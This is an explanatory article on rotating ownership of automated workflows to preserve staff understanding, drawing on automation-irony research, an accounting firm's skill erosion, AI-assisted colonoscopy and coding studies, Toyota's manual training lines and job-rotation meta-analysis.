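# Rotating ownership of automated workflows to preserve staff understanding

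## What does it mean to rotate ownership of an automated workflow?

Rotating ownership of an automated workflow means putting one person in charge of it and passing that role to someone else on a schedule, so that over time several people know the process from start to finish. People who no longer do a job tend to forget how it is done, and may then be unable to check the automation, repair it or do the work themselves when it stops. Rotation is meant to prevent this. Researchers have seldom tested it directly, and most of the evidence comes from related practices in factories, control rooms, cockpits and software teams.

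A workflow is a sequence of steps that turns a request or input into a finished result, whether people or software perform them. Its owner is the person who is responsible for its results, has the authority to change it and must act when it fails. End-to-end understanding means knowing what each step does, why it is there, how the steps depend on one another and how they fail.

### Six people and an invoice workflow

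Suppose a company's suppliers send their invoices by email. Software compares each invoice with the purchase order, which lists what the company agreed to buy, and the warehouse receipt, which lists what arrived. If all three match, the software approves the invoice and adds it to the next payment run. Otherwise, it sends the invoice to a person. Six employees in the finance department take turns as the workflow's owner, the person responsible for it. If each turn lasts two months, each employee owns the workflow for two months of the year and does other work for the remaining ten.

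Companies were comparing these three documents long before the software existed. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes Ford's accounts payable department in the early 1980s, where staff had to match 14 items of data across the same three documents before Ford could pay a supplier. The department spent most of its time on mismatches. In the invented company, the software does the matching, but a person still has to handle the mismatches.

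### What the owner has to do

Owning a workflow means answering for its results, approving changes to what it does, and responding when it fails. If the company pays a supplier twice, the owner must explain how that happened and find out whether other suppliers were affected. The owner's approval is needed to let the software ignore price differences of up to 3 per cent instead of 1, for example, or to replace the model that reads the invoices. If the warehouse records stop arriving one morning and every invoice looks like a mismatch, the owner decides whether to hold all payments or let some through.

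A company can split these duties between people. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates accountability for deploying a workflow of AI agents and for its outputs from accountability for configuring and tuning it. It expects the two to be combined where the agents lead the work. In the invoice example, one person holds both, which matters for learning because someone who approves a looser price check but never hears about the resulting overpayments can't find out that the change was bad.

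Putting one person in charge of a whole process is an old idea. Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, used to pass each application through a long chain of departments. It replaced that process with "case managers", who were fully responsible for an application from its arrival to the issue of a policy. Hammer counts up to 30 steps and 19 people in the old process, while MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor* reports 40 steps and 80 jobs. Both report that the typical application took less than a week after the change. Unlike an invoice owner, who takes over a process that software already performs and hands it on after two months, the case managers did the work themselves, with software to help them, and kept the job.

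A person can therefore hold the title of owner and do almost nothing. An owner might receive a weekly report (2,000 invoices paid, 40 exceptions, all cleared), sign it and return to other work without ever having to ask why the 40 failed or whether the software was right to pass the 2,000. One high-tech manufacturer in the MIT Sloan Management Review article came close to this. It created a low-status role to coordinate orders for its key accounts, and the people in that role never got the information they needed from the departments they were supposed to coordinate. That case concerns service to customers, so it bears on learning only by analogy, but the analogy seems sound because people learn how a process fits together by making decisions about it and seeing the results. If a company rotated an empty title among six people, they would learn almost nothing about the workflow.

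### What rotating ownership is not

Researchers who study work use the word "rotation" in several senses and mix them up. Mlekus and Maier (2021), in *More Hype Than Substance?*, gathered 56 studies of rotation and found the labels so unreliable that they classified each study by what was measured rather than by its label. They use "job rotation" to mean a sideways move within an organisation, with no change in pay or rank, usually to another function or department. An invoice clerk who moves to the purchasing department for a year is on job rotation. Task rotation happens within one job, as when the clerk enters supplier details in the morning and chases late approvals in the afternoon.

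Rotating ownership fits neither description well. The six employees stay in their posts, so it is not job rotation. It resembles task rotation in that respect, but the employees hand over responsibility for the whole workflow, and they do so every few weeks or months, whereas task rotation often happens within a day or a week. This difference affects which research findings apply. Mlekus and Maier cite an argument by the economists Eriksson and Ortega that rotating people among tasks within a function is efficient only when they already have experience of those tasks and need little training. Rotating ownership is meant to spread that experience, so it has to work even when some of the people rotating lack it.

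Software teams use an on-call rotation, a schedule by which engineers take turns responding to failures of a running system. This covers only one of the owner's duties. An engineer on call may restart the invoice software at midnight without having any say in what counts as a mismatch, and may have nothing to do in a quiet week. In shadowing, one person watches another work. The observer may see every step but makes no decisions and isn't responsible for the results. Shadowing is clearly useful during the handover, the period in which an outgoing owner passes knowledge and responsibility to the next, but a company that did nothing more would still have one owner and five people who had only watched.

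Good case managers are harder to find when the role covers a wider set of tasks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. In insurance, few people are both expert underwriters and good at persuading customers to buy. A company that rotates ownership among six people has to find or train six with this range of skills, instead of the one it would need as a permanent owner.

### Four uses of understanding

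"Keeping staff who understand the process" can mean several things, and a scheme that serves one of them may do little for another.

One use is noticing wrong output. In August 2020 Citibank mistakenly wired the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon the full principal of their loans. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeal court later rejected the lenders' defence for keeping the money, because the debt was not yet due and the transfer was odd enough to put them on notice of a mistake. The ruling concerned what the recipients should have suspected, but the same clue would help anyone checking payments. A person who only compared the sum with the size of the loan might well have missed the error, because seeing it required knowing when the money was owed. The invoice workflow can fail in the same way, for instance by paying a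 genuine invoice twice because the supplier appears in the records under two names, even though each payment passes every check.

Taking over after a failure requires a different sort of knowledge. When ransomware locked thousands of computers and servers at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, staff worked with pen and paper for the first days, and some plants switched to manual procedures to fill orders. According to Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return to help keep production going. The article appeared on the news site of Microsoft, which Norsk Hydro had called in to help. This account suggests that the company had lost some of its fallback, the human ability to do or direct the work when automation fails, when these employees retired. It also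 suggests that people who have done a job for years can still be useful at it after they leave, which is mildly encouraging for rotation schemes with long gaps between turns.

Payments to suppliers can be disrupted in the same way. After a cyber incident at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025, its suppliers suddenly stopped receiving cash. The Guardian's *Jaguar Land Rover restarts some of its computers after hack* notes that payments first restarted through workarounds. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) said on 25 September that the company had increased its computing capacity for invoicing and was clearing the backlog. In the same position, someone at the invented company would have to work out which suppliers cannot wait, where to find their bank details with the system down, and who may sign.

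The third use is improving the process, and Ford is the better example of this. Its managers first planned to cut the accounts payable staff, more than 500 people in North America, by about 20 per cent through tidier procedures and new computers. Then they learned that Mazda, a smaller company, managed with five. The changes they settled on were largely outside the department. Purchasing staff now entered each order in a shared database, the clerk at the loading dock checked deliveries against it, and Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Three items had to match instead of 14, and where Ford introduced the new process it needed 75 per cent fewer people. Someone who knew only the matching step would probably have tried to make the matching faster. Hammer was a consultant who promoted this kind of redesign, so he had reason to pick striking successes. Ford's managers also came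 to understand the whole process by studying it, not by rotating owners, so the case is evidence that such understanding is valuable but does not show how staff should gain it.

Finally, rotation should help a company keep its understanding of a workflow when the one person who knows it leaves. Hammer describes a company that still sends its foreign accounts to the corner desk because, twenty years earlier, Mary sat there and spoke French. Mary has left and the company no longer trades in France, but the step remains. Automation can put such a step in code, where nobody sees it and questions it. BambooHR's *When AI Runs the Workflow, Mentorship Becomes an Operating Requirement*, a software vendor's page and so a weak source, uses the term "orphan AI" for an agent whose documented owner has left without a successor. It recommends a register of owners with a succession plan. A register ensures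 that someone is named as owner, but rotation should do more, because after one full round five other people at the company have held the job.

Rotation can probably serve the last of these four uses most easily, because a second competent person already removes the worst of the risk. Taking over looks by far the hardest, because an owner can spend two months supervising software that pays invoices without once paying an invoice by hand.

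### Bainbridge's ironies

That difficulty is central to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper that later writers on automation keep coming back to. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper had less than three pages of text, by the count in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017).

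Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The two most important are watching that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge argues that a once experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people retrieve what they use often, and the kind of knowledge that lets an operator improvise in a strange situation "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom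 teaching does not replace that practice. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Some manual operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it.

Monitoring a system works no better. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The invoice owner who signs the weekly report is in much the same position. It is also hard to see how a person can judge a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than people do. Bainbridge adds that the automated plants of her day may have depended on the skills of the former manual operators who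 monitored them, and that no one could expect later generations of operators to have those skills. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Much of this carries over to the finance department. The software pays the ordinary invoices and leaves the disputed ones, so an employee hired after the automation has to handle disputes without ever having processed the ordinary invoices that show what normal looks like. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, extends the argument from control rooms to office work, where AI agents do the work and a human monitors them. Some of the argument applies less well to finance, because invoices do not go into oscillation and a payment run can usually wait an hour while someone thinks. Bainbridge herself allowed that when a process is simple and cheap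 to stop, the straightforward answer is to have it stop automatically.

The concern comes from Bainbridge's paper, but the paper doesn't support rotating ownership. It reported no new data and never proposed the practice. Bainbridge offered her remedies as "suggestions for discussion". Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Both remedies give operators frequent practice in the work itself, whereas rotation gives them a period of responsibility followed by a long gap. An invoice owner could follow her advice by clearing a batch by hand every Friday. If she only holds the role for two months, she will have to rely on what she remembers when she returns ten months later.

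## How do people lose their understanding of a process once it is automated?

Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a machine gradually lose the ability to take over from it. One of the most detailed accounts of this in an office comes from a Finnish firm that withdrew its accounting software in 2015 and found that its accountants could not do the software's job. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) used it to explain how people lose this ability.

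### An accounting firm withdraws its software

A fixed asset is something a business buys to use for years, such as a building or a machine. Accountants spread its price over those years and call each year's share depreciation. In Finland, a company may record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return. Suppose it buys a machine for €50,000 and records €10,000 of depreciation in its accounts for the first year but deducts only €6,000 for tax. Someone has to record the €4,000 difference and carry it forward until the two sets of figures agree again. Once a company has hundreds of assets and several years of differences, an error is very hard to trace. The law changes often and there is little official guidance on how to fill in the forms, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

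The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and does other companies' accounts. In 2008 it introduced software just for fixed assets. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and how it should depreciate. The software then calculated both sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. A help function showed how the software had reached a figure, and the vendor updated the program when the law changed. One accountant, the "key user", attended outside training and taught the others.

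In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to run all their accounting on one system. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. The accountants had told managers what they wanted from the new system but couldn't list everything the old one did. One function the firm left out, apparently as a "luxury feature", allocated the differences between accounts and tax.

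Nobody allocated the differences by hand either, because the accountants didn't know anyone had to. Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the vendor whose software it had just dropped, and they traced the missing amounts. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

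Relearning the work was slow. The accountants could still open old client files in the withdrawn software, and they worked backwards from its figures to its rules. They studied the manual and the tax regulations, asked colleagues in other departments, solved example cases together in workshops and wrote instructions for the next person. Managers sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses and made attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. AccComp also changed the team leader's role, so that he would help only when nobody else in the team could solve a problem. Like rotating ownership, this was meant to ensure that several people knew the work, but the researchers do not describe anyone taking turns.

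The 2018 and 2023 papers almost certainly describe the same firm. Both call it AccComp, call the replacement system ConsoSyst, and date the switch to 2015. Both list five interviews from spring 2017 with the same lengths to the minute, and one accountant's remark about a tax query appears in both in nearly the same words. The papers are easy to mistake for separate cases because they give the withdrawn software different pseudonyms and the 2023 paper does not list the earlier one in its references. The 2018 paper says AccComp had used the software for over a decade, while the 2023 paper says seven years. The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews and the 2023 paper on 25, some from 2020.

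This is one small case. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They were looking back over several years, and nobody had tested them before or after the software arrived. The researchers also showed their explanation to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised it from their own work. This makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't show that the causes work as described.

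### From reliance to forgetting

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues diagram their explanation as causal loops, in which a change in one thing eventually affects that same thing again. The diagram starts with burdensome work. People can lighten the burden slowly, by doing the work attentively until they are good at it, or immediately, by handing it to software.

Handing a task over to software starts another loop. The software does the job well, so people stop worrying about it and pay less attention to the task. Their skill then declines, which makes the task harder for them and gives them one more reason to leave it to the software. At AccComp, the accountants' attention weakened in three ways.

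The first was awareness of the activity, which means keeping track of the steps in a process, whoever performs them. The accountants could press a key to see how the software had reached a figure, but they rarely did. One accountant, Amy (the names are pseudonyms), said that people stop thinking for themselves when the thinking has already been done "behind the software".

The accountants also stopped keeping up their competence. Tax law kept changing, and the vendor built each change into the program. Amy often stopped listening during internal training because she felt it was more about the software than the accountants. AccComp required only the key user to attend outside courses.

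Finally, the accountants stopped checking the software's reports before sending them to the tax agency. When the agency asked about an unclear item, an accountant called Mary copied the software's suggested answer into her reply. The three habits probably also weakened one another, since a person who no longer follows the steps has little basis for judging the result.

Managers were in a similar loop. The software saved time, so the unit got more done, and its managers saw no reason to insist on training or test anyone's skills. Without that pressure, the accountants paid even less attention. Even the help function may have contributed, because knowing an explanation was available reassured the accountants.

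The accountants already had much of what a workflow owner has. Several of them worked on fixed assets, and they were legally responsible for their clients' records. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, serious misconduct in tax reporting can, in extreme cases, send an accountant to prison. Even so, they did not stay attentive for seven years. If the six employees in the invoice example took turns holding this kind of responsibility, they would probably become inattentive too.

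### Why nobody noticed

Before AccComp had the software, its reports often contained errors, and its accountants routinely answered questions from the tax office. The questions were a nuisance, but they showed the accountants what they had misunderstood. Once the software removed the errors, the questions almost stopped. Auditors did not complain either, and the accountants appeared to be doing better work than before.

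The accountants' managers saw correct reports arriving on time, and a correct report looks the same whether or not the person who sends it understands it. Carol, who headed the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised by how little her staff knew. When she asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow that the system was in a way "too perfect" (*Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating impact on businesses*, 2025). His team learned of the problem only because an accountant mentioned it in passing.

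Programmers who practise with AI present the same difficulty. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, argues that one person may use AI in place of practice and another may use it to practise better, and that their AI-assisted work can look identical although only the second is learning. As evidence, he followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and compared the site's records with the entry lists of supervised contests that ban AI.

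*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared people's results on logic puzzles with and without AI help. Participants who asked for help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. Their scores while using AI overstated what they could do alone. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the AI, and the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change. The overstated scores are the more useful finding for a manager, because the only way to learn whether staff could take over a process is to watch them do it without the software. AccComp did not do this until it was forced to.

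### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Sue, an accountant who had worked at AccComp for 15 years, had done fixed-asset accounting before the software came, and she forgot things she had once known. Amy, another accountant there, had not done this work before the software, so she had little to forget. The 2018 paper separates the two cases, while the 2023 paper calls both "skill erosion".

Sue could probably manage with a refresher and some old files, but Amy needed to learn the subject. In the first years after a company automates a process, most of its staff are like Sue. As they leave and others replace them, more and more are like Amy. A rotation scheme that gives each new owner only a short reminder will fail staff who never learned the process.

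The best-known measurement of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a failure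 to learn the skill in the first place can't explain the drop.

The drop in detection may still have other explanations. The centres chose the AI days at random, but this does not rule out other causes because the comparison is between two periods, not two kinds of day. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but after adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation or some other change over time remains possible. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

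These doctors also may not have forgotten anything. They kept doing colonoscopies throughout, many without AI, so they were never out of practice. A fall within three months looks more like the result of searching less carefully when the AI was off. If so, what the study found is closer to the complacency at AccComp than to the slow decay of an unused skill.

A later trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. The data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, which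 excludes the 31% drop estimated in Poland but not a smaller one. The trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could also have missed a decline in finding those. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. On this evidence, it is an open question whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy.

The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI, and their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI and adjusted for differences between patients, the rate was no better than at the start. This is weak evidence because some of the doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), but it suggests that people can get better results with AI without becoming more skilled themselves.

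Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning directly. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant, GPT-4o, and the other half had only web search and the library's documentation. Everyone did a coding task with Trio and then took a quiz on it.

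The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI developer behind the study. (Anthropic's chart shows the second figure as nearer 65%, which fits the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 reported by the newsletter Engineer's Codex.) A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why a program goes wrong. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which was not a significant difference. Some participants saved time by handing all the coding to the AI, but they learned less.

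This is better evidence of cause than the Polish study, because access to the AI was assigned at random. However, it covers a single short task, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted if both groups had kept using Trio for a month. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' conclusion that the paper proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The paper doesn't prove this. None of the programmers lost a skill, since none of them had known the library. The experiment does show that people can complete a task with AI and come away knowing less about it than people who did it themselves. An employee who first encounters the invoice workflow as its owner, with an assistant to answer every question, is in a similar position. The debugging result is the most worrying for that employee, because diagnosing failures is a large part of the owner's job.

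### Knowing a step and knowing the process

A person can lose a manual skill and still know how the process fits together. A finance clerk who has not paid a supplier by hand for five years may fumble with the payment screen but still know that the company checks the warehouse receipt to avoid paying for goods that never arrived. Conversely, someone may be quick at correcting mismatched invoices without knowing what happens to them next.

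AccComp's accountants lost some of their skill and some of their knowledge of the process. They struggled to calculate depreciation, and they did not know that someone had to allocate the differences between accounts and tax. The gap in knowledge seems to have done more harm. An accountant who has forgotten how to do a step can look it up or ring a consultant, but only if she knows that the step exists. AccComp found out about the missing step only when other people noticed that the figures were wrong.

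The Polish and Norwegian studies measured one skill, spotting growths on a screen. They did not test whether the doctors still understood the rest of the procedure, and there is no reason to think the doctors had lost that understanding. Shen and Tamkin went further, because their quiz covered the ideas behind the library as well as reading and debugging code. But a library is one component of a program, and their participants did not have to follow a piece of work through several departments. The only evidence here on end-to-end understanding is a few accountants' descriptions of what they had forgotten. Their account is believable and quite specific, but it can't show how common the problem is or how fast it develops.

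### Skills that nobody needs any more

Forgetting is often harmless. Drivers of automatic cars forget how to change gear, and few of them miss it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this and add that keeping up a useless skill takes time that people could spend on a useful one. AccComp's accounting manager was glad that his staff had regained their competence, but he also said that automation was the right choice because profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin. The software had saved the firm a lot of work for years. Neither paper compares those savings with the effort of relearning, so the case does not prove that AccComp was wrong to automate. One could equally conclude that its mistake was to withdraw the software without finding out what it did.

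A company can safely let a skill go if nobody there will have to use it at short notice and nobody needs it to judge whether the result is right. Changing gear in an automatic car meets both conditions. Fixed-asset accounting at AccComp met neither, because the accountants remained responsible for the reports and the firm's managers could change its software at any time. The first condition matters less when outside help is available. The vendor's consultants rescued AccComp, and a company might reasonably plan to hire in a rare skill when it needs one. But it then depends on the vendor, which can charge more as a result, and it still needs someone who can tell that something is wrong.

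Companies may not know in advance which skills meet these conditions. Penttinen told Athow that something redundant now may not be later. He suggests that before companies give up the knowledge, they ask how likely it is that the tool will become unavailable or the rules will change. He also argues, reasonably, that people get their better ideas about a process by dealing with its tedious details, though his study did not test this.

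The owner of the invoice workflow needs to know why the three documents must match and what counts as a good reason to pay when they don't, because otherwise she can't check the software. Nobody needs to stay quick at typing in suppliers' names and addresses. It is harder to say whether anyone needs to remain able to pay suppliers by hand, but if the software could be down for a week and some suppliers can wait only two days, at least one person in the department should be able to do it.

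## Does taking turns at the work preserve understanding?

A company that rotates ownership hopes that when the software fails, several people could pay suppliers by hand, or at least work out what went wrong. This assumes that whoever takes over the invoice workflow will deal with the work itself, not only with reports about it, and will learn how it fits together by doing so. It also assumes that she will still know this months after handing the role on, and that it will help her respond to a failure better than a colleague who never had a turn.

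Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. The owner may have a quiet two months and spend them signing reports. She may clear 40 exceptions a week from a checklist and learn only the checklist. She may know the workflow well in March and forget most of it by December. Or she may remember all of it and find that the failure calls for something else, such as persuading the bank by telephone to release a payment. Even someone who finds each claim plausible should therefore not be too confident that all four are true. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41% (0.8 to the fourth power).

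Being responsible for the work did not keep AccComp's accountants in contact with it. People might still learn from doing the work themselves again, which Toyota has tried in its factories and psychologists have tried in a flight simulator.

### Toyota makes crankshafts by hand

Mitsuru Kawai joined Toyota at 15 and worked in the forging shop, shaping hot metal with pliers and a hammer. By 2014 robots did almost all the forging, and Akio Toyoda, the company's president, had asked Kawai to promote craftsmanship in its plants. In a story The Japan Times carried that April, Bloomberg's reporters described a visit to Toyota's oldest plant, where people in one corner had taken over from robots and were hammering glowing metal into engine crankshafts. Kawai told the reporters that Toyota had to get back to basics and sharpen its manual skills.

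Kawai did not want to get rid of the robots, and manual work remained a small part of what the plant did. Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who has written several books about Toyota, explained the purpose of the manual work in Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota*, an article on a construction company's website. Kawai believed technicians and engineers could improve the automated lines only if they understood forging in every detail. They would make a part by hand, look for wasted effort and then look for the same waste in the automated process.

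In 2023 Kawai told Toyota Times, the company's own news site, that as the machines got better, there were fewer defects and stoppages, so workers had fewer chances to learn how to deal with them. That reason would have made sense at AccComp too. Kawai worried that people would come to assume that making things meant pressing a button.

The most specific example of learning this way comes from welding. Bork (2018), in *Automotive manufacturing requires human innovation*, interviewed Kawai for the magazine of Roland Berger, a consultancy. Kawai had noticed that the robots welding the base of the Land Cruiser left a seam that was too wide and had a few defects. He shut down the robot line and had people do the welding. They could see where the groove was a millimetre wide and where it was half that, and they adjusted as they went. Toyota used 10% less welding wire as a result. The workers then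 programmed the robots themselves. After that, one employee could check the seams, whereas three had previously had to re-weld them. In this case, welding by hand taught people something they could program into the robots. But the account is Kawai's own, and an engineer who measured the grooves might have discovered the same thing.

The savings in crankshaft production are harder to assess. NZ Herald, which printed a longer part of the Bloomberg story, reports that Toyota had introduced about 100 manual workspaces in its Japanese factories within three years, and had cut material-related waste from making crankshafts at its Honsha plant by about 10%. These are Toyota's own figures from about 2014, and Bloomberg did not explain how the company calculated them. Toyota was also trying to cut its fixed costs after losing money in the recession, so some of the saving may have had nothing to do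 with manual work.

Bloomberg also reported, without giving lengths, that lessons from the manual work had helped Toyota shorten the production line by 96% in three years. A 50-metre line would have shrunk to two metres, which is hard to picture unless Toyota replaced the whole line with something like a single workstation. Liker, who visited Kawai at the same plant, reports a much smaller change, a 50% cut in the floor area of the manual training line. Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes* (2013) describes the improvement as a halving of the lines' "complexity". These are different measures and may refer to different lines, so they neither support nor disprove Bloomberg's figure. The same story also gives 96% as the share of production in which robots take part at another plant, Motomachi, so someone may have mixed up two numbers. The claim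 is best left out of any argument for rotation.

Other details of the Toyota story are also unreliable. The manual training line came from the company's plant in São Bernardo, Brazil. Liker writes that Toyota set up the line 75 years earlier, while Toyota UK's *TNGA explained* dates it to 1970. Liker must be wrong, because the plant was only 60 years old when it closed in 2023. He also writes that Kawai has been tasked with raising productivity by 2% every month for 50 years. Compounded, that would multiply productivity by more than 100,000, so it can only have been a target.

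Some of the practice has continued. Toyota Times' *Nurturing People to Take on Challenges* (2024) describes a "TPS Fundamentals Line" at Honsha, which is probably the line from Brazil (TPS is the Toyota Production System, the company's method for eliminating waste). Workers still operate parts of it mainly by hand, and some 300 people toured it in 2023. Another division at Honsha keeps some welding tasks for people so that they can train. Since 2017, Toyota's Kamigo engine plant has also had a training area where employees learn on mass-production and automated lines. According to Toyota Times' *The Kamigo Plant's Efforts to Connect History to the Next Generation* (2025), the aim is for people to work out how things that have become "black boxes" function. The articles do not mention what became of the 100 workspaces.

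Toyota's experience is some evidence that people learn from doing automated work by hand and can use what they learn to improve the automation. But these are training lines, and Toyota does not describe workers taking turns being responsible for an automated process. Neither Toyota nor Liker compares workers who trained by hand with workers who did not, or shows how much of the training workers remember a year later or whether it helps them when a robot breaks down.

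### Ten minutes back at the engine gauges

An experiment in a simple flight simulator came closer to testing how people respond to a failure. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave each participant three jobs to do at once over three 30-minute sessions. Steering to stay on target and managing the fuel were always manual. Software did the third job, watching the engine gauges for faults, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

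In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then gave them back to the software. In a second group, only the participants who had been catching too few faults did this. The comparison group left the gauges to the software throughout. All three groups did badly in the first 40 minutes with the software. After the ten manual minutes, the first two groups caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed.

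*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, includes an earlier account by the same three researchers and Brian Hilburn. It appears to describe the same experiment, though the participants may have been different. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the faults the software missed in the first 40 minutes. After the ten-minute manual turn, the two groups that could take the gauges back caught about 62%. According to another paper in the collection, the comparison group caught roughly 30% in the block immediately afterwards. In an earlier experiment, people who did the whole job without software had caught over 75%. The short manual turn therefore seems to have recovered about two-thirds of what people lose when they only watch.

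With 18 people in three groups, each group can have had only about six, which is very few. Also, people picked because they have just done badly tend to do better next time whatever happens to them, which could make a manual turn look useful when it was not. But the group where everyone took a turn improved about as much, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tried the manual turn with experienced pilots, who missed fewer faults to begin with and still improved.

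The improvement faded over the following blocks. In a further experiment, participants took the gauges back twice within about two hours, and they did better overall after the first turn than before it. The researchers inferred that repeated turns could prevent the problem indefinitely. Two hours of data is weak evidence for that, but the result does suggest that the benefit of one turn has to be renewed.

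The participants may not have learned anything during those ten minutes. People could read the gauges quite well when the job was theirs. More likely, the manual turn made them look at the gauges again, and their attention then drifted back to the other two jobs. People are unlikely to forget what an engine fault looks like within half an hour, but they can easily stop paying attention. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that a spell of manual work can make people more alert, which is useful, but not that it builds lasting knowledge.

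The experiment also differs from rotation because its participants went on watching the same gauges after their turn. At the invented company, the five employees who don't currently own the invoice workflow aren't watching it, and may have been away from it for months. The experiment better supports Bainbridge's suggestion of regular short periods of manual control than it supports rotation. Clearing a batch of invoices on Friday might help the current owner spot more of the software's mistakes on Monday, but it would not help the colleague who gave up the role last spring.

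The participants also did not have to repair the engine or run it without help. Another experiment in Morrison's collection tested what happens when people have to take a task back. In it, 24 people did all three jobs by hand, let the software do one of them for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. Their performance did not suffer. This is reassuring about short breaks, but ten minutes is too short to expect anyone to lose a skill. Hilburn later pointed out that the evidence for switching tasks between people and machines this way, including evidence that it preserves manual skill, generally came from control and monitoring tasks. Office work can involve both control and monitoring, but knowing why an invoice needs a warehouse receipt is different from noticing that a gauge has moved.

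### Workplaces that rotate their staff

Most research on rotation in real workplaces is correlational, meaning that researchers check whether people or companies that rotate more also do better in other respects, without changing anything. Of the 56 studies that Mlekus and Maier combined, 46 were correlational, eight were experiments and two were quasi-experiments, in which researchers study the effect of a change but do not assign people to it at random. The studies had 284,086 participants in total.

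Rotation had a correlation of 0.32 with labour flexibility, or how easily an employer can move staff from one task to another, and 0.13 with productivity. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. If all three measures follow the usual bell curve, about 60 out of every 100 cases with above-average rotation would also have above-average labour flexibility. About 54 would have above-average productivity, compared with 50 by chance alone.

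The correlation between rotation and competence development, the outcome closest to learning, was also 0.13, but it was not statistically significant. This estimate is less precise than the one for productivity, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.30, compared with 0.03 to 0.24. It comes from only four studies, and their results are compatible with a useful benefit or none at all. Mlekus and Maier's analysis therefore provides little support for the claim that rotation develops competence, though it does not show that rotation fails to do so.

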